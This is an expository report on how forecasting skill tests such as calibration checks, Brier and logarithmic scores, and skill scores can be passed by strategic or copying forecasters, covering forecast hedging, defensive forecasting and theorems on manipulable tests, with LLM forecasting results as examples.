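# How Strategic and Copying Forecasters Pass Skill Tests, and What Stops Them

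## What a forecasting skill test measures

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 12% chance that a central bank cuts its rate in March. Weather services issue these forecasts every day, economists and political analysts issue them occasionally, and in the last few years researchers have collected thousands from large language models. A single forecast is hard to fault. If a forecaster gives rain a 25% chance and it rains, that alone doesn't show the forecaster was wrong. Evaluators therefore usually collect many forecasts, wait for the outcomes and compute a statistic from both. A skill test consists of such a statistic and a standard for passing.

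Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the statistic that is now standard, after meteorologists had argued about the right one for more than half a century. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, was already worried about forecasters "playing the system". He observed that forecasters can often work out how a forecast will affect their score more easily than they can predict the weather.

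Scores on a small set of questions may barely distinguish a forecaster who does research from one who copies the market price. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that a group at the investment firm Bridgewater ran on live prediction markets in August 2025. Traders on these markets buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so anyone can read the price as a probability. The system searched the news, reconciled the estimates of several independent agents and produced its own probability without seeing the market prices. On the 64 markets that had closed by 26 August, it scored 0.1002. (Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.) A forecaster who did no research and repeated the market price on each question would have scored 0.1111. The two results are statistically indistinguishable on so few questions, and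 a modest increase in the number would not have helped much. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a proposal for a forecasting benchmark, calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a true edge of 0.01 over the market takes about 1,400 resolved questions.

### Calibration

The most natural check on a forecaster is calibration, which means that events given probability p happen in about a share p of cases. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) takes its definition from the statistician Philip Dawid, who proposed taking all the days when the forecast chance of rain was close to some value and checking on what proportion of them it rained. The paper also cites failures that the psychologist Philip Tetlock found among political and economic pundits. Optimists gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came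 true 12% of the time.

The definition only works if forecasts repeat. If every forecast is a different number, each group contains a single event, which gives no frequency to compare with the forecast. In practice, testers round the forecasts or sort them into ranges such as 60 to 80%.

Calibration is desirable in a forecast, but it is weak evidence of knowledge. Someone who knows only that it rains on three days in ten can say 30% every morning and stay well calibrated indefinitely. Even a forecaster who does not know that rate can guarantee calibration by using a suitable procedure, which the next section describes.

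### Scoring rules and honest reports

A scoring rule assigns a number to each pair of forecast and outcome. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the two, with the outcome written as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% costs 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. (Brier himself added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his scale ran from 0 to 2, and his figures are twice what the modern convention gives.)

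The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecast of probability p by −ln p if the event happens and by −ln(1 − p) if it does not. The two rules differ most in how they penalize confident errors. When an event does not happen, raising the forecast from 99% to 99.9% increases the Brier penalty only from 0.980 to 0.998, but it increases the logarithmic penalty from 4.6 to 6.9. At 100%, the logarithmic penalty is infinite.

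What the two have in common is that both are proper. A proper scoring rule is one whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports what it believes, and it is strictly proper if every other report does worse. For the Brier score the proof is short. Let the forecaster believe that the event has probability q, and let it report p. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

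Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. A forecaster who believes 70% therefore expects a penalty of 0.21 if it reports 70%, 0.25 if it reports 90%, and 0.30 if it reports 100%.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that the linear score, which rewards a forecaster in proportion to the probability it gave to what happened, is improper despite its intuitive appeal. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.58 from reporting 70% and 0.70 from reporting 100%, so it has an incentive to claim certainty.

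A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to report their beliefs honestly, but it doesn't ensure that those beliefs are informative. A forecaster who has no idea about any of the questions and says 50% every time is reporting honestly. The incentive to be honest also depends on forecasters caring only about their expected score, which they no longer do when there is a prize for coming first.

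### Sorting and labelling

To get from a score to something like knowledge, it helps to take the score apart. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, describe forecasting as two jobs done at once. The forecaster sorts days into bins, putting all the days with the same forecast together, and it labels each bin with a probability. Their decomposition gives each job its own score:

Brier score = refinement + calibration.

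The calibration score is the average squared gap between a bin's label and the frequency of rain in that bin. Refinement is the average variance of the outcomes inside the bins, and it is low when each bin holds days that turned out alike. Within one bin, the mean squared distance of the outcomes from the label equals their variance plus the squared distance from their mean to the label. Averaging this identity over the bins gives the equation.

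In Foster and Hart's example, it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, because it rains on all of the 100% days, none of the 0% days and half of the 50% days. The table adds two forecasters who separate rainy days from dry ones perfectly but give them the wrong probabilities. The one who says 75% and 25% also comes from Foster and Hart.

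| Forecast on odd (wet) days | Forecast on even (dry) days | Refinement | Calibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The forecaster who says 50% passes a calibration test and the one who says 75% and 25% fails, although only the second has noticed the pattern. The Brier score ranks the second forecaster higher. But it gives the worst possible score to the forecaster in the last row, who knows the pattern exactly and reports it backwards. Anyone with that forecaster's record could reverse the forecasts and predict the weather perfectly.

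Foster and Hart conclude that testers should judge expertise by the Brier score rather than by calibration alone, and they locate the expertise in the refinement part. Their reason is that calibration errors can be corrected afterwards without any expertise. If it rained on 40% of the days when a forecaster said 70%, changing each 70% to 40% removes the calibration error but leaves the refinement the same. Relabelling can't separate wet days from dry ones that the forecaster put in the same bin, which takes some knowledge of the weather. Suppose rain nearly always comes in spells of exactly two days, so that a second wet day follows the first with probability 90%. A forecaster who has spotted this can keep a separate bin for days that follow the first day of a spell, and the variance in that bin is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If rain instead follows a series of fair coin tosses, every bin has a variance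 near 0.25 in the long run, and even the best forecaster will look no better than one who always says 50%.

Much of the applied literature uses a three-part version from the meteorologist Allan Murphy, in which the Brier score is uncertainty plus reliability minus resolution. Uncertainty is the variance of all the outcomes, reliability is another name for the calibration score, and resolution measures how far the frequencies in the bins are from the overall frequency. Refinement is uncertainty minus resolution.

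Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that the split into calibration and refinement holds for every proper scoring rule, not just squared error. They also construct two perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts for the same events, where the first is at least as well refined as the second under the Brier score but less well refined under another proper rule. Which of two forecasters sorts events better can therefore depend on the rule the tester chooses.

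### Skill relative to a reference

A raw score also depends heavily on the questions. Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.075 on 76 market questions from an existing benchmark and 0.126 on 1,610 questions that the group had selected to be harder. The system had not deteriorated. To allow for this, forecasters of the weather long ago adopted the skill score, which for the Brier score is

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ reference forecast's score).

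Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, forecasts exactly as good as the reference have a skill of 0, and worse ones have a negative skill. The traditional reference is the climatological forecast, which repeats the event's long-run frequency every time. Brier's own example was a set of ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19 on his scale. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42, so the set had a skill of 0.55.

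*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) makes the same comparison for six language models from 2024 and 2025, which answered prediction-market questions without search. On questions that resolved after mid-2025, forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" for every question scored 0.216. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 0.183, a skill of 0.15. The smallest, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.234, which is better than always answering 50% but worse than the base rate, giving it a skill of −0.08. The reference score is slightly better than a forecaster could have expected to achieve with a base rate, because Li and colleagues computed the frequency from the outcomes of those same questions, which no one could have known in advance. Brier saw this problem too, and his reference score rises from 0.42 to 0.44 when the climatological guess is 20% instead of the true 30%.

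The choice of reference affects the skill score far more than that detail does. On the 1,610 harder questions, Alur and colleagues' system has a skill of 0.50 if the reference is a constant forecast of 50%, and −0.14 if it is the market price, which scored 0.111. A forecaster who copied the market price would have a skill of 0.56 against the constant forecast and zero against the price.

Dividing by the reference score can also reward dishonest reports. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose the reference forecast is a 20% chance of rain, the forecaster agrees with it, and the tester computes the skill score on that one question. An honest report of 20% always earns zero. A report of 1.5% has an expected skill of about 0.69, because the day will probably be dry, and the reference's error is then so small that dividing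 by it turns a trivial improvement into a large one. Murphy showed that the gain from such hedging fades as the number of independent forecasts grows, provided the tester divides one average score by the other. Subtracting the scores avoids the problem. The reference's score does not depend on the forecaster's report, so the difference between the two scores is as proper as the Brier score.

### Accuracy, knowledge and addition

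People use skill tests to answer at least three different questions: whether the forecasts are accurate, whether the forecaster knows anything, and whether the forecaster adds to what is already public. Accurate forecasts can come from someone who adds nothing to public information, and a forecaster with new information can still forecast inaccurately.

Accuracy is easy to measure with a proper score, given enough events. But a forecaster can be accurate without knowing anything about the particular events. If only 2% of the events on a list ever happen, forecasting 2% for all of them gives a Brier score of about 0.02, which looks excellent. Conversely, a forecaster who knows the alternating rain pattern perfectly but reports it backwards gets the worst possible score.

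A forecaster adds something if including its forecast makes a combined forecast more accurate. On the 1,610 questions, the AI system was less accurate than the market, scoring 0.126 against 0.111 (lower is better). But when Alur and colleagues combined the two, giving the system about a third of the weight, the mixture scored 0.106, better than either alone. Someone who already had the market price and looked only at the accuracy ranking would have discarded a useful forecaster. Someone without the price would have wanted it first, since it was the more accurate of the two.

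An analyst who has learned something that nobody else knows may still report the consensus, which adds nothing to what the public knows. Someone with no special knowledge of the events, meanwhile, can improve a miscalibrated public forecast using only its published record. For example, if events given a 70% chance have happened 40% of the time, that person can change the 70s to 40s.

In this report, an informed forecaster knows the true probabilities or has some private information about them. An uninformed forecaster has only public information about the events. In *Calibration and Expert Testing*, a survey of the theory, Olszewski (2015) uses an extreme version of the uninformed forecaster, who knows the test but nothing about the data.

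The other two terms describe how a forecaster chooses its reports. A strategic forecaster reports whatever will pass the test or win the prize, whether or not it believes the report. Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*, contrasts the true expert, who knows the law governing the data and reports it, with an uninformed strategic forecaster who only wants to pass. This contrast is natural for studying tests, but an informed forecaster can also be strategic. A copying forecaster repeats or lightly adjusts a public forecast, which is a probability anyone can read, such as a market price or the median of a crowd.

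A strategic forecaster can pass by tracking the statistic the tester will compute and choosing each report to move it towards the passing mark. A copying forecaster can pass because its reports are as accurate as the source it copies, which draws on other people's research.

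## Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

A strategic forecaster can stay calibrated without knowing anything about the events it forecasts. The standard formal result concerns a precise version of Dawid's calibration check. In Pomatto's statement of it, the tester divides the range from 0 to 100% into m equal intervals, and the forecaster may announce only their midpoints. With ten intervals, the possible forecasts are 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. The forecaster passes if, in the long run, the frequency of rain after each forecast is within 1/(2m) of that forecast. With ten intervals, this means it must rain on 60 to 70% of the days with a 65% forecast. Forecasts whose share of days shrinks to zero don't count.

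This test is attractive because the tester needs no theory of the weather. Dawid proved in 1982 that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and reports them passes with probability one, whatever those probabilities are. But in 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass too. For any number of intervals, there is a randomised procedure that passes with probability one on every possible sequence of wet and dry days, including sequences chosen by an opponent who knows the procedure.

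### Why the forecaster has to randomise

A forecaster whose fixed rule turns the past record into a single forecast can't have such a guarantee. The counterexample goes back to Dawid and the statistician David Oakes. An adversary who knows the rule can work out each forecast in advance and make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. It then rains on every day with a forecast of 40% and on no day with a forecast of 60%. Against this adversary, every forecast from any such rule is wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

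Now suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each morning to choose between forecasting a 49% and a 51% chance of rain. The adversary may know about the coin, but must choose the weather before it lands, so it can't make it rain only on the 49% days. Over many days, the frequency of rain will be about the same after either forecast. If that frequency is close to one half, both forecasts are nearly right. If the adversary makes it rain more often, both forecasts are too low, and the forecaster can move to a higher pair. The adversary can exploit only the gap between the two forecasts, and *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) shows that the forecaster can make this gap as small as it likes.

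If the adversary sees which forecast the coin selected before choosing the weather, the defence fails and the counterexample works again. This isn't a concern when forecasting rain, but it might be when forecasting what a bank's depositors will do, because they can respond to the forecast.

### Forecast hedging, step by step

Several procedures achieve what Foster and Vohra proved possible. A particularly simple one for yes/no events comes from Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*. The forecaster uses only the grid points 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1. For each grid point x it keeps a running error,

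e(x) = (frequency of rain on the days with forecast x) − x,

which is positive if it has rained more often than the forecast implied. Grid points that the forecaster hasn't used yet have an error of zero. Each day it does one of two things:

1. If some grid point has an error of exactly zero, it forecasts that value.
2. Otherwise it finds two neighbouring grid points, x and the next one up, y, where e(x) is positive and e(y) is negative. It forecasts x with probability |e(y)| ÷ (|e(x)| + |e(y)|), and y with the remaining probability.

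Such a pair always exists in the second case. It can't rain on fewer than 0% of days or more than 100%, so the error is positive at the bottom of the grid and negative at the top, and must change sign in between. The probabilities make the expected error of the chosen grid point zero.

Suppose the grid is 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, and the forecaster takes the lowest option when it has a choice. The forecaster faces a version of the adversary above, who knows each morning's probabilities but not the draw, and makes it rain whenever the average forecast is below 50%. The draws on days 6, 7 and 9 are random and could have come out differently.

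| Day | Forecaster's probabilities | Forecast drawn | Weather | Error of that forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% for certain | 0% | Rain | +1.00 |
| 2 | 25% for certain | 25% | Rain | +0.75 |
| 3 | 50% for certain | 50% | Dry | −0.50 |
| 4 | 75% for certain | 75% | Dry | −0.75 |
| 5 | 100% for certain | 100% | Dry | −1.00 |
| 6 | 25% with probability 0.40, 50% with 0.60 | 25% | Rain | +0.75 |
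| 7 | 25% with probability 0.40, 50% with 0.60 | 50% | Rain | 0.00 |
| 8 | 50% for certain | 50% | Dry | −0.17 |
| 9 | 25% with probability 0.18, 50% with 0.82 | 50% | Rain | 0.00 |
| 10 | 50% for certain | 50% | Dry | −0.10 |

On the first five days, the forecaster tries each unused grid point in turn, so the adversary knows which one is next and the forecaster does as badly as any fixed rule would. On day 6, the errors change sign between 25% (+0.75) and 50% (−0.50). The forecaster therefore forecasts 25% with probability 0.50 ÷ 1.25 = 0.40 and 50% with probability 0.60, which makes the expected error 0.40 × 0.75 − 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.

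A common summary of such a record is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average size of the errors, weighted by how often the forecaster used each forecast. It is 0.80 after day 5 and 0.475 after day 10. After that, the adversary can't keep it high. Rain on the mixing days usually corrects the error at 50%, and each dry day that follows disturbs it slightly less than the one before. The 25% forecast stays badly wrong, but the forecaster draws it less and less often. After 1,000 days the ECE is about 0.006 on average.

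The proof that this works against every adversary is short. Let X be the sum of n(x)e(x)² over the grid, where n(x) is the number of days with forecast x. If today's forecast is c and the outcome is a (1 for rain, 0 for dry), X changes by

2e(c)(a − c) − e(c)² + (e(c) − a + c)²/n(c),

where e(c) is the error before today and n(c) includes today. The last term adds up to something that grows only like the logarithm of the number of days, so it disappears from the daily average.

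In the first term, a − c is the sum of a − m and m − c, where m is the midpoint of the two neighbours. The expected value of e(c)(a − m) is zero whatever the weather, because the forecaster chose its probabilities to make the expected value of e(c) zero. The other part, e(c)(m − c), is at most |e(c)|/(2N) because the neighbours are 1/N apart. (When the forecaster picks a single forecast without randomizing, e(c) is zero and so is the term.) The first two terms together therefore add at most 2|e(c)|/(2N) − e(c)² in expectation, which is never more than 1/(2N)². So the expected daily average of X is at most 1/(2N)², and the expected ECE is at most its square root, 1/(2N).

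That guarantee is 12.5 percentage points on the coarse grid in the table and half a point on a grid of whole percentages. Foster and Hart point out that no procedure on the same grid can guarantee a smaller error, since rain might fall independently each day with probability 1/(2N), which is 1/(2N) away from the nearest grid point.

### Choosing forecasts to cancel past errors

Foster and Hart suggest that "backcasting" would be a better name for this than forecasting, because the forecaster only repairs its past record. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer had already built a general theory on this idea. In *Defensive Forecasting* (2005), they represent a test as a gambler called Skeptic, who bets at the odds the forecaster announces. Skeptic starts with one unit of money and may never make a bet that could put him in debt. If the forecast probability of rain is p, a stake of s on rain wins s(1 − p)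 if it rains and loses sp if it doesn't. A negative stake is a bet on dry weather. If the forecasts are the true probabilities, Skeptic has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying his money by 100, so the tester has good reason to reject the forecasts if he does.

Suppose that each morning Skeptic has to announce his stake for every forecast that the forecaster might give, and that the stake varies continuously with the forecast. If the stake is zero at some forecast, the forecaster gives that one. Otherwise, by continuity, the stake is either always positive or always negative. If it is always positive, the forecaster says 100%, and Skeptic pays full price for a bet on rain. If it is always negative, the forecaster says 0%. In all three cases, Skeptic's money can't increase, whatever the weather does.

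This forecaster doesn't randomise, which seems to contradict Dawid and Oakes, but the continuity requirement makes this possible. When Vovk and colleagues set the Dawid adversary against a defensive forecaster, the forecasts converge to 50%. It rains whenever the forecast is slightly below 50% and stays dry otherwise. A tester who splits the days at a forecast of exactly 50% will see the failure, but one who can read the forecasts only to a limited precision will not.

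*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes the method in two steps. The forecaster first writes down how the tester will score it. It then picks each forecast so that the new error, whichever way the event turns out, can't reinforce the errors already in the record. In the paper's simplest example, the tester only compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. The forecaster can say 0% on the first day, then 100% after each wet day and 0% after each dry one. After T days the two averages differ by at most 1/T. If rain falls on odd days only, this forecaster says 0% before every wet day and 100% before every dry day, so it passes the test with the worst possible Brier score.

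Calibration is harder to achieve, but the method is the same. For each candidate forecast p, the forecaster adds up its past errors, giving the most weight to days when its forecast was close to p, and chooses a p for which the sum is zero. Vovk and colleagues tried a version of this on 1,000 simulated fair coin tosses followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. During the coin tosses, the forecasts were almost indistinguishable from the running frequency. They fell fairly quickly after the zeros began, then rose again after the ones began, with a pause around 50%.

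This achieves smooth calibration, which is weaker than Dawid's version because it lets errors at neighbouring forecasts offset each other. But the forecaster doesn't have to randomise, so it can publish each forecast before the outcome, even if people will react to it. It can also achieve ordinary calibration by rounding its forecasts at random. On a grid of 5-point steps, it would round 89% to 90% with probability 0.8 and to 85% with probability 0.2, which keeps the average at 89%.

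A forecaster with no private knowledge can also meet requirements stronger than calibration. Vovk and colleagues let the weights depend on side information, such as the season or the wind direction, so that the forecasts are calibrated within each kind of day as well as overall. Perdomo and Recht combine smooth calibration with a guarantee that the forecasts' Brier score approaches that of the best linear formula based on the same side information.

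### How fast the error shrinks

All these guarantees concern the long run, so it matters how long that is. Theorists usually study how fast the total calibration error over T days grows against the worst adversary. Dividing the total by T gives the daily average. If the total grows like T<sup>2/3</sup>, for example, the average shrinks like T<sup>−1/3</sup>, so halving the average takes eight times as many days.

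That was the best known rate for more than two decades after Foster and Vohra's result. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, explains where it comes from. With a grid of m points, rounding adds an error of about T/m, and the difficulty of keeping m separate records in balance adds about √(mT). A finer grid reduces the rounding error but increases the balancing error. Their sum is lowest with around T<sup>1/3</sup> grid points, which makes each about T<sup>2/3</sup>.

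Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) were the first to improve on the T<sup>2/3</sup> bound, in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*. They noticed that the forecaster can correct some old errors by giving a forecast that differs from the day's true chance of rain. If it has rained too often on the 60% days, the forecaster can say 60% on days when the true chance is only 40%, because those days are more often dry and will bring the frequency back down. They turned this into a game in which one player points at cells in a row and the other marks them with plus and minus signs, which show the direction of the uncorrected errors. Each new mark allows the second player to erase minus signs to its left and plus signs to its right. A good strategy for erasing signs gives a total error below T<sup>2/3</sup>.

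Their proof established that such a forecaster exists, but did not give an efficient way to compute its forecasts or say how large the improvement is. Zhang gave an efficient algorithm in July 2026. In October, Dai and Fishelson (2026) proved the first explicit exponent, 0.662942288, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*. The gain over two thirds is tiny, and halving the average error still takes about 7.8 times as many days.

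In the other direction, Dagan and colleagues proved that an adversary can force a total error of order T<sup>0.54389</sup> on any forecaster, even if the adversary must fix the whole weather sequence in advance. A procedure that reached this limit would need about 4.6 times as many days to halve its average error. Nobody yet knows where the true rate lies between the two exponents.

The best possible guarantee for smooth calibration is a total error that grows like √T over T days, so four times as many days halve the average error. Forecasters with this guarantee already existed, but it wasn't obvious that no forecaster could do better, because against fair coin tosses a forecaster can do much better by adjusting its forecasts slightly to offset past errors. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) constructs an adversary that makes past errors harder to offset.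 The adversary raises the chance of rain when there has been more rain than the forecasts implied, and lowers it when there has been less. If the imbalance reaches √T/3, it makes every remaining day rainy or every remaining day dry, whichever prevents the forecaster from reducing the imbalance.

### Why the procedure doesn't sort the days

None of these guarantees gives the forecaster any ability to tell wet days from dry ones. This is easiest to see in the coarsest version of Dawid's test, which has two intervals and allows only forecasts of 25% or 75%. The forecaster passes if it rains on at most half of the 25% days and at least half of the 75% days. In a procedure Pomatto presents for this case, the forecaster says 75% if it has rained on at least half of the earlier 75% days. Otherwise, the forecaster says 25% if it has rained on at most half of the earlier 25% days. If neither condition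 holds, the forecaster chooses between 25% and 75% at random.

Suppose again that it rains on odd days only. The forecaster says 75% on the first day, and it rains. All of its 75% days so far have been wet, so it says 75% again, and the second day is dry. Half of its 75% days have now been wet, which is still enough for it to say 75% on the third day. It will keep saying 75% every day, and it will pass. All the days are in one bin and half of them are wet, so its refinement score is 0.25, no better than for someone who says 50% every day. Its Brier score is 0.3125, against 0.0625 for a forecaster who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days, yet this coarse test passes both.

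The same limitation applies to forecast hedging on a fine grid. The forecaster records only how often it gave each forecast and how often rain followed, not the order of the wet and dry days, the wind, or anything else that might distinguish tomorrow from today. Foster and Hart note in *Calibeating* that an expert who switched to such a procedure would have to ignore any patterns they had found.

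A defensive forecaster with side information can do better. If it rains every other day and the forecaster's input is yesterday's weather, the formula "1 minus yesterday" predicts the rain perfectly, and the forecaster's Brier score will approach zero. But someone must first suspect that yesterday's weather is relevant. Perdomo and Recht stress that such forecasts are only as good as the formulas they are compared with, and that no algorithm can ensure in advance that any of those formulas will fit.

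Calibration is still useful to people who act on forecasts. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose old sales forecasts were uncalibrated, so the purchasing team had learned to order more than the forecasts suggested. When the retailer introduced a much more accurate and calibrated model, it lost money until the team stopped ordering extra.

The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight reported in 2019 that it had given about a 10% chance to 107,962 outcomes, and that 9% of them had happened. Foster and Hart argue that such records shouldn't surprise anyone, because calibration is so easy to achieve, though they don't suggest that the site was hedging its forecasts. They propose checking whether forecasters' current errors tend to offset their past ones, as they would under forecast hedging.

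## Why most tests of a single forecaster can be passed by ignorance

If a test of a single forecaster uses only the forecasts and the outcomes, and almost never fails a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then an uninformed forecaster who knows the test can almost always pass it too. Adding more checks to a calibration test therefore mostly doesn't solve the problem, even if the tester also looks at what happened after dry spells and how much probability the forecaster gave to the weather that actually occurred.

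*Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) gives an example in which the forecaster has to beat a fair coin rather than be calibrated. The tester multiplies the probabilities that the forecaster gave to each day's actual weather, and the product must exceed the one from forecasting 50% every day. Over ten days there are 1,024 possible weather sequences, and the coin gives each a probability of 1/1,024. An uninformed forecaster picks one sequence at random and forecasts as if it were impossible and each of the others had a probability of 1/1,023. Its first forecast is therefore 49.95% or 50.05%. It beats the coin unless the weather follows the sequence it ruled out. Because it picked that sequence at random, it passes with probability 1,023/1,024, whatever the weather does.

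The tester could demand a wider margin, but some climates might really behave like a coin toss, and in those even a fully informed forecaster would have no margin. Pomatto's test already fails informed forecasters in such climates, because they can at best tie.

### Why the pass mark has to be low

A simpler test makes the conflict easier to see. The tester records which outcome the forecaster called more likely on each of 100 days, counting 50% as a call for rain, and passes the forecaster if those calls were right on at least 40 days. An informed forecaster is right with probability at least one half each day, so it passes with probability at least 98.2%. That minimum occurs when every day's weather is a fair coin toss.

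Now suppose an uninformed forecaster tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to say 60% or 40%. It is right with probability one half each day, whatever the weather, so it also passes with probability 98.2%. With a pass mark of 60 days, it would fail more than 97% of the time, but so would an informed forecaster in the unpredictable climate.

Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that every test of this general kind has the same weakness. His theorem covers tests that end after a fixed number of days and have two properties:

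1. The verdict depends only on the forecasts actually made and the outcomes that followed. This is a sequential test (the literature says "prequential").
2. Whatever process generates the weather, a forecaster that reports its true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is some small number.

For any such test, a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can randomise their forecasts so that they pass with probability at least 1 − ε − δ on every possible weather sequence, where δ can be as small as the forecaster likes. Theorists call a test with this weakness manipulable.

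### The proof as a game

*Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) sketches a proof that treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. The forecaster chooses a theory, possibly at random. A theory is a rule that gives a forecast after every possible record of past weather. Nature chooses a process, which is any probability distribution over the possible weather sequences. The forecaster wins by passing the test, and nature wins if the forecaster fails. V(P, ζ) is the probability that the forecaster passes when nature chooses the process P and the forecaster draws its theory from the distribution ζ.

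Suppose first that nature has to commit itself and the forecaster finds out what it chose. Nature may try to confuse matters by mixing. It might, for example, toss a coin to decide between a climate where it rains on 80% of days and one where it rains on 20%. But a mixture of processes is itself a process, with forecasts that anyone can compute by Bayes's rule. In this example, the chance of rain is 50% on the first day and 68% on the second if the first was wet. The forecaster simply reports these numbers. Because the test passes every truth with probability at least 1 − ε, and the mixture is one of the possible truths,

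min<sub>P</sub> max<sub>ζ</sub> V(P, ζ) ≥ 1 − ε.

In reality the forecaster has to choose first, without knowing P. Here the proof uses the minimax theorem. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss and both may randomise, the order in which they commit to their mixtures makes no difference to the value of the game. The theorem needs V to be linear in each side's mixture, which it is, since V is an average over both sets of random choices. The forecaster has infinitely many theories to choose from, so the proof uses a version of the theorem due to Ky Fan, and this is where the small loss δ comes in. The result is

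max<sub>ζ</sub> min<sub>P</sub> V(P, ζ) ≥ 1 − ε − δ.

So a single ζ passes with probability at least 1 − ε − δ against every P. For any weather sequence, some P produces exactly that sequence with probability one. The same ζ must therefore pass with probability at least 1 − ε − δ on every individual sequence, which proves the theorem.

In the 100-day test, nature's best choice is to toss a fair coin, and the forecaster responds by tossing one to guess. In general, the proof shows only that a suitable ζ exists, and finding it may require solving an enormous game. Procedures like forecast hedging avoid this difficulty, but only for particular tests such as calibration.

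### Tests without a deadline

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) show, in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, that an uninformed forecaster can still pass when the tester can wait as long as they like before failing a forecaster, provided that any failure comes on some definite day. The tester can even see the forecaster's whole theory at the outset, but a decision to fail the forecaster on a given day can't depend on what the theory predicts for later days. The result covers every such test that passes the truth, and the uninformed forecaster's loss is again arbitrarily small.

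*Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) removes the requirement that failure come on a definite day. The tester may look at the entire infinite record of forecasts and outcomes before deciding, as in Dawid's calibration test. The only restriction is that the verdict be a Borel function of the record, which allows any rule built from finite checks by countably many steps and limits. Standard minimax theorems fail for such tests, so Shmaya relies on a result about infinite games by the logician Donald Martin. He also shows that the Borel condition matters, using the axiom of choice to prove that some non-Borel test can't be manipulated by any uninformed forecaster, though the proof doesn't produce a test that anyone could carry out.

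Neither result implies the other. Shmaya's tester sees only the forecasts actually made, while Olszewski and Sandroni's can also check what the forecaster would have said up to that day if the weather had been different.

### What the theorem does not show

The uninformed forecaster has to know the test or, if the tester draws one at random, the odds of each test, since the draw is then one more chance event in the game. But no single strategy can pass every test, as Olszewski and Sandroni show with an example using two days of weather. Each of the four possible sequences has its own test, which fails the forecaster only if that sequence occurs and the forecaster gave it a probability below 5/8. An informed forecaster passes each test with probability over 3/8. No theory can give two sequences a probability of 5/8 or more, so however the forecaster randomises, at least one sequence gets 5/8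 or more with probability at most 1/4. If the tester guesses that sequence and uses its test, the uninformed forecaster passes with probability at most 1/4 when the sequence occurs.

The theorem is about pass-or-fail tests that an informed forecaster must be able to pass whatever the true probabilities are. It doesn't imply that informed and uninformed forecasters get the same score. If the chance of rain is 90% on some days and 10% on others, an informed forecaster and the guesser are both nearly certain to pass the 100-day test. But the informed forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.09 and the guesser one of 0.26, so a tester who had both records could easily tell which was better.

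The difficulty comes back when the tester has only one record and has to set a pass mark for the score. An informed forecaster of fair coin tosses would say 50% every time and has to pass, so anyone who says 50% every day also passes, in any climate. A bad score could mean that the forecaster is ignorant or that the weather is unpredictable, and a tester who knows nothing about the weather can't tell which.

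There are four main ways around the theorem. Each gives up one of its assumptions, and each has a price.

### Asking for a complete theory

A weather forecaster normally gives one forecast a day, so the tester never learns what the forecaster would have said if yesterday had been dry. A tester could instead require a complete theory in advance, with a forecast for every day after every possible record of earlier weather. Such a theory includes claims like "if it rains tomorrow, it will rain the day after too", which the tester can count against it today, before anyone knows whether it will rain tomorrow.

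Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that this makes a non-manipulable test possible. Their proof assumed the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. In *A Nonmanipulable Test* (2009), Olszewski and Sandroni explicitly constructed such a test without that assumption.

The test starts from a numbered list of weather sequences that come arbitrarily close to every possible sequence. The list might contain, for instance, every sequence with only finitely many wet days. For a given theory, a level of strictness k and the sequence numbered i, the tester finds the first day n that meets a condition. Under the theory, the probability that the weather follows the sequence through day n but departs from it later must be at most 1/2<sup>k+i</sup>. Under the theory that every day is a fair coin toss,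 n is k + i.

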